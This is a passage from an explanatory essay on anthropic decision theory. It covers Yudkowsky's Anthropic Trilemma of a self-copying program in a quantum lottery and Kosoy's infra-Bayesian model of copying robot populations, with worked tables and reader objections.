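The table gives the stake in each case. Numbering the rooms restores the hypothesis's full influence on an agent that averages, even though the numbers don't affect whether an observation is good. An agent that cares about its worst-off copy ignores the 50-copy hypothesis because some copy will almost certainly make the bad observation whichever way the arms move, which is the opposite of the best-copy agent's reason for ignoring it.

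These two agents differ when a hypothesis doesn't fix the number of copies. If there may be any number from 1 to 50, the worst case for the best-copy agent is a single copy, which gives it a stake of 0.8. The worst case for the worst-copy agent is 50 copies, which gives it a stake of 0.005. Under the original transform, the worst-copy agent would have nothing at stake under any hypothesis, because a copy that makes the bad observation might always be running somewhere. The monotonicity principle therefore has the same cause as the suppression of hypotheses with too many copies. In both cases, the agent's choice doesn't affect the loss because what it wants to bring about or prevent may already be happening.

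## What should an agent expect when its own actions create copies?

In most of the examples so far, the number of copies was a fact about the universe that the agent couldn't change. But a computer program could arrange to be copied, and the copying might depend on what happens to it. Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) asks whether a program could make itself likely to win a lottery this way.

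### Winning the lottery by being copied

The program buys one of a billion tickets in a quantum lottery, where every ticket wins in some branch of the universe. It goes to sleep before the draw. If its ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program, wakes them for ten seconds to see the result, and merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, the program just wakes up.

Suppose a trillion copies have a trillion times the weight of one. If the total weight starts at 1, the winning branch has a billionth of it, and copying raises that to 1,000. The losing branches together stay at about 1, so when the program wakes up, it should be 99.9 per cent sure of seeing that it has won. Merging the copies seems to change nothing, since a program can't detect how many processors it runs on.

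Yudkowsky lists five responses and finds a problem with each. One is to accept the conclusion, but then a program could use a little computing power to steer its own future into whichever branch it liked, and nobody else could ever detect this.

Bostrom suggested that the program should expect to have won five seconds after waking, but to have lost after fifteen. This breaks the ordinary rules of probability. The result doesn't change between those times, so if the probability of having won is 0.999 at five seconds, it should also be 0.999 at fifteen. Under Bostrom's answer, it falls to one in a billion.

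Another response is to deny that any future experiences are yours in particular. On this view, the question of what you will see next has no answer, but selfishness stops making sense too. Yudkowsky doubts that a selfish person could calmly jump off a cliff on the reasoning that somebody else would hit the ground.

One could also deny that extra copies add any weight. In a universe large enough to contain every possible brain, this view brings back the problem of Boltzmann brains, because real observers can no longer outweigh those formed by chance by being more numerous. It also may not prevent the trick, because the computer could show each copy a slightly different scene and make it forget the difference before merging, so there would be a trillion different people for ten seconds.

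Yudkowsky observes that quantum branching avoids the problem. When a branch splits into a trillion, the new branches share its weight, and if they merge, their weights add up to the original. But he sees no reason why copying programs on ordinary computers should follow a similar rule.

Several readers of *The Anthropic Trilemma* blamed the merging in their comments. One argued that merging N people into one destroys N − 1 of them, so the chance of being the surviving winner falls back to one in a billion. This explains Bostrom's numbers more naturally, since most of the winners die. Another reader proposed skipping the merger and spending the prize on computers that keep all the copies running in lockstep forever. A third pointed out that selfish copies would have to divide the prize. If it were $1 billion, each would get a tenth of a cent. This objection removes the financial reason for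 the trick, but it doesn't apply to things that all the copies can enjoy in full, such as the pleasure of winning.

A commenter who had been thinking about copying since 1997 preferred to drop such probabilities, as updateless decision theory does. This is difficult because many human preferences are about what we expect to experience. For example, if you are going to be tortured in an hour, should you spend that hour making copies of yourself who won't be tortured? The theory can't be applied to this question until someone translates the fear of torture into a preference between policies. The commenter knew of no significant progress when asked again twelve years later.

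### A population that grows

Kosoy has argued that infra-Bayesianism solves the trilemma. She starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. In her anthropic version, a robot's action can lead to several next states at once, each with its own robot. Every robot follows the same policy and remembers its whole history. Kosoy asks what a robot picked at random from the population will remember.

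In her first example there is only one action, so the policy doesn't matter. A robot in state s₀ moves to s₁. A robot in s₁ becomes two robots, one in s₀ and one in s₁. A single robot starts in s₀ and after one step remembers s₀s₁. It then splits into a robot that remembers s₀s₁s₀ and one that remembers s₀s₁s₁.

At step 3 the robot with history s₀s₁s₀ has one successor, and the robot with history s₀s₁s₁ has two. At step 4 the five robots remember s₀s₁s₀s₁s₀, s₀s₁s₀s₁s₁, s₀s₁s₁s₀s₁, s₀s₁s₁s₁s₀ and s₀s₁s₁s₁s₁. The first two descend from s₀s₁s₀ and the other three from s₀s₁s₁.

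| Step | Robots | Descended from s₀s₁s₀ | Descended from s₀s₁s₁ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

The numbers of robots are Fibonacci numbers, so the ratio tends to the golden ratio, about 1.618.

An ordinary probabilistic hypothesis can't match both step 2 and step 3. To match step 2, it must give the history s₀s₁s₁ a probability of 1/2. To match step 3, that probability must be 2/3, because two of the three robots then remember beginning this way. The fraction of robots with this history changes because some robots have more successors than others. But the probability of a history has to equal the total probability of its continuations, so the hypothesis can't assign a different value at each step.

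The same conflict appears in a puzzle from *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma*. Suppose someone makes 99 copies of you, one at a time, always from the original. If you have a 50 per cent chance of still being the original after each step, your chance after all 99 is 0.5⁹⁹, or less than 2 in 10³⁰. A commenter called the multiplication a mistake and expected an even chance of being told that he was a copy after the last step. A head count gives neither figure, because a person chosen at random from the final 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of being the original. The multiplication keeps the chance of having come through the first step as the original at 1/2, but 99 of the final 100 people did so. The commenter's even chance is right only for someone who already knows that they are either the original or the newest copy.

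One reader of Kosoy's proposal suggested removing the difficulty by treating each robot's whole memory as its state. The chance that a robot's memory begins with s₀s₁s₁ can then be 1/2 at one step and 2/3 at the next without contradiction, because each probability is for a different population of robots. Kosoy replied that her robots already remember everything. She wanted a single hypothesis of the usual Cartesian kind that a randomly chosen robot could learn from its own history and continue to use.

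While answering, Kosoy discovered that her first example does have such a hypothesis in the long run. An s₁ robot eventually has about 1.618 times as many descendants as an s₀ robot. In a late population, a robot looking back will find that s₁ was followed by s₁ about 62 per cent of the time (1.618/2.618) and by s₀ about 38 per cent of the time. Only the last few steps differ, because most descendants of the robots at those steps don't exist yet. Kosoy showed that the same calculation works whenever there are finitely many states, only one action, and a way to get from every state to every other. To prove her point, she needed an example with a choice of actions.

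### When later actions change what to expect now

In the second example there are two states and three actions:

- Action c moves a robot to s₀ or s₁ with equal probability.
- Action a doubles a robot in s₀ and leaves a robot in s₁ as it is.
- Action b doubles a robot in s₁ and leaves a robot in s₀ as it is.

One policy alternates c and a, and the other alternates c and b. Starting with 1,000 robots, we can expect roughly these numbers:

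| | Robots in s₀ | Robots in s₁ | Share who remember c leading to s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After c | 500 | 500 | 1/2 |
| After c, then a | 1,000 | 500 | 2/3 |
| After c, then b | 500 | 1,000 | 1/3 |

The next c sends every robot to s₀ or s₁ with equal probability, so the two groups grow equally fast from then on and the shares stay at 2/3 or 1/3. Although c physically works the same way under both policies, a typical robot will remember that c led to s₀ about two times out of three if the robots keep alternating c and a, and about one time out of three if they alternate c and b.

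So what a robot should expect from c depends on what it will do afterwards. A Cartesian hypothesis can't express this, because it allows an observation to depend only on earlier actions. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, because the contents of the opaque box depend on a choice the agent hasn't made yet. Kosoy's example has no predictor, though, and the robots' later actions only determine how many of them will remember each result.

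The reader offered a simpler case that is closer to Yudkowsky's lottery. A robot gambles until it wins and then copies itself at every step. To add numbers, suppose that each gamble has a 10 per cent chance of winning and that 1,000 robots start. After one step, 10 per cent have won. After three steps there are about 1,390 robots, and 400 of these, or 29 per cent, remember winning on the first try. That share approaches 55 per cent as the steps continue.

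These figures assume a population large enough to contain both winners and losers. If only one robot gambled and only one outcome occurred, a robot chosen from whatever population resulted would still have just a 10 per cent chance of having won the first gamble. This is presumably why Yudkowsky specified a quantum lottery, in which the winning and losing branches both exist.

### An adversary who guesses the policy

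Infra-Bayesianism already had a method for Newcomb's problem, which Kosoy explained in an earlier interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021). The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction, so an imaginary adversary, Murphy, may choose any prediction. But if the agent's action proves the prediction wrong, the agent enters a state of infinite reward called Nirvana. The worst case is therefore always a correct prediction. With $1,000,000 at stake in the opaque box and $1,000 in the other, taking only the opaque box gets at least $1,000,000 and taking both gets at least $1,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

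No observation can contradict the belief in Nirvana, absurd as it sounds, because an accurate predictor never makes a mistake. Kosoy and Appel later found a more natural way to write it. The agent's hypothesis assigns an empty set of probability distributions to a false prediction, meaning that such a prediction is impossible. The minimum reward over an empty set is infinite by convention.

For a population of robots, Kosoy proposes the following hypothesis:

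1. Murphy picks a time step n and guesses the policy that the robots follow until then.
2. A simulation runs the whole population under the guessed policy until step n, and one robot's history is drawn at random.
3. The agent sees the observations in that history, one after another.
4. The agent enters Nirvana if it acts differently from the history, or once step n has passed.

In this version, Nirvana gives the best ordinary reward forever (a loss of 0) instead of an infinite reward. Murphy usually prefers a late n, because an early n gives the agent more time in Nirvana.

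Suppose the loss in the second example is the share of c's results that were s₁. If the agent plans to alternate c and a, Murphy has to guess this, because if he expected a robot to take b, its next action would contradict him. The simulated histories then contain s₁ about a third of the time, compared with about two thirds if the agent plans to alternate c and b. The agent therefore chooses a, which is also best for the average robot.

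A finite reward for discovering a false guess doesn't always stop Murphy from making one. Suppose a correct guess gives the agent a loss of 0.3, while a false one gives it 0.8 if the agent never finds out and 0 if it does. Murphy will guess falsely whenever the chance of discovery is below 62.5 per cent. With an infinite reward, any nonzero chance would deter him. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, which develops the infinite version, says that the finite one works only when the predicted situations are not extremely unlikely and not too far in the future.

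Even an infinite reward for proving a prediction wrong doesn't help if the prediction can never be tested. Kosoy's example in the interview is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Murphy can leave the large box empty by predicting that the agent would take both. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't prove him wrong. Kosoy's remedies, both of which she called a little hacky, are to give such situations an infinitesimal probability or to add a little randomness so that they sometimes happen.

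This weakness could also affect the robots, although Kosoy doesn't discuss it. Her definition allows an action to leave no robot behind. If a fourth action deleted a robot in s₀, Murphy could guess that every robot deletes itself on reaching s₀. Only robots that had always seen s₁ would then survive until step n, so the agent would see only s₁ and could never contradict the guess. Its worst-case loss would be 1 under every policy, even though no robot actually has to delete itself. The proposal therefore seems to need either a ban on such actions or some added noise.

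### What Kosoy claims for the proposal

The hypothesis agrees with what an average robot remembers at any step, since Murphy may choose any step. Kosoy infers that the average robot will learn the hypothesis if it is learnable at all. The average utility in a late enough population should then be at least close to the best that the hypothesis guarantees. She thinks this is also the best average that any policy could achieve, but says that somebody should check. She thinks ordinary Bayesian agents most probably can't learn to act well in such environments, but doesn't regard this as proven.

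Her most surprising claim is that the same conclusions should hold for any fixed way of weighting the robots. The examples above weighted every robot equally. Suppose instead that two copies each inherit half the weight of the robot they came from, as quantum branches do. In the first example, the histories s₀s₁s₀ and s₀s₁s₁ each keep a weight of 1/2 forever. In the second, c leads to s₀ half the time whether the robots take a or b afterwards. This weighting removes both the conflict between time steps and any reason to copy oneself after a win.

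One policy can serve both ways of counting, because the typical robot under each has a different history. After 3,000 uses of c, each followed by a, a typical robot by head count remembers about 2,000 results of s₀, and a typical robot by inherited weight remembers about 1,500. A policy can therefore assign them different actions. Kosoy concludes that a theory of knowledge doesn't have to choose one method of counting minds, and compares the methods to frames of reference.

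This works best for robots with long memories. Someone facing a single lottery has no record from which to learn a way of counting, so they still have to decide which future people to care about and how much. A commenter on *On the Anthropic Trilemma* similarly argued that anthropic reasoning is constrained only through the decisions it leads to.

Kosoy did not apply the proposal to Yudkowsky's lottery, but we can, if we imagine a billion robots who each hold a different ticket and treat merging as deleting all but one of the winner's copies. Winners make up 99.9 per cent of the robots during the ten seconds before the merger, and one in a billion afterwards. Murphy will choose a step after the merger, so an agent that plans for the worst case should plan on the ordinary odds of winning, and the trick fails. The proposal does not defeat the trick if the copies never merge, because almost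 all the robots are still winners at late steps, which gives an agent that cares about the average robot a reason to copy itself.

The reader also asked how the model could handle an environment that erases memories. Kosoy answered that it was only a toy model and didn't include memory erasure. A fuller version would make an agent's action depend on its present memory, which might be false, rather than on its true history. It would also need a rule for determining how many agents there are and what each one sees from the physical state of the world. Infra-Bayesian physicalism later supplied such a rule, but it doesn't determine how many agents share a history.

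### Copying in infra-Bayesian physicalism

That omission makes IBP treat the second example differently. After c and a, there are 1,000 robots in s₀ and 500 in s₁, but they have only two distinct histories. There are also two histories after c and b. Under either policy, the universe runs the agent's program on both results of c, so doubling the robots in one state makes no difference unless a later c gives the copies different observations.

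IBP thus leads to Yudkowsky's fourth response, that identical copies add no weight. By the quantum bounds described earlier, the probability that no copy wins can be above 0.9999, with or without the copying. Showing each winner a different scene would make the copies diverge, but this wouldn't help under the best-copy rule, because one winner is as good as a trillion. The trick could work for an agent in the newer version of IBP that averages over distinct histories. If a billion robots ran its program, each with a different ticket, showing a trillion winners different scenes would make nearly all the distinct histories winning ones.

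Agents that count copies and agents that don't can also favor the same disturbing policy. If a person is going to be tortured in an hour, both can favor making copies who will be spared, even though this does nothing for the person who will still be tortured. Let the loss be 1 for a person who is tortured and 0 for one who isn't. Making 99 copies who will be spared lowers the average loss from 1 to 0.01. An IBP agent with the best-copy loss needs only one such copy to lower its loss to 0.
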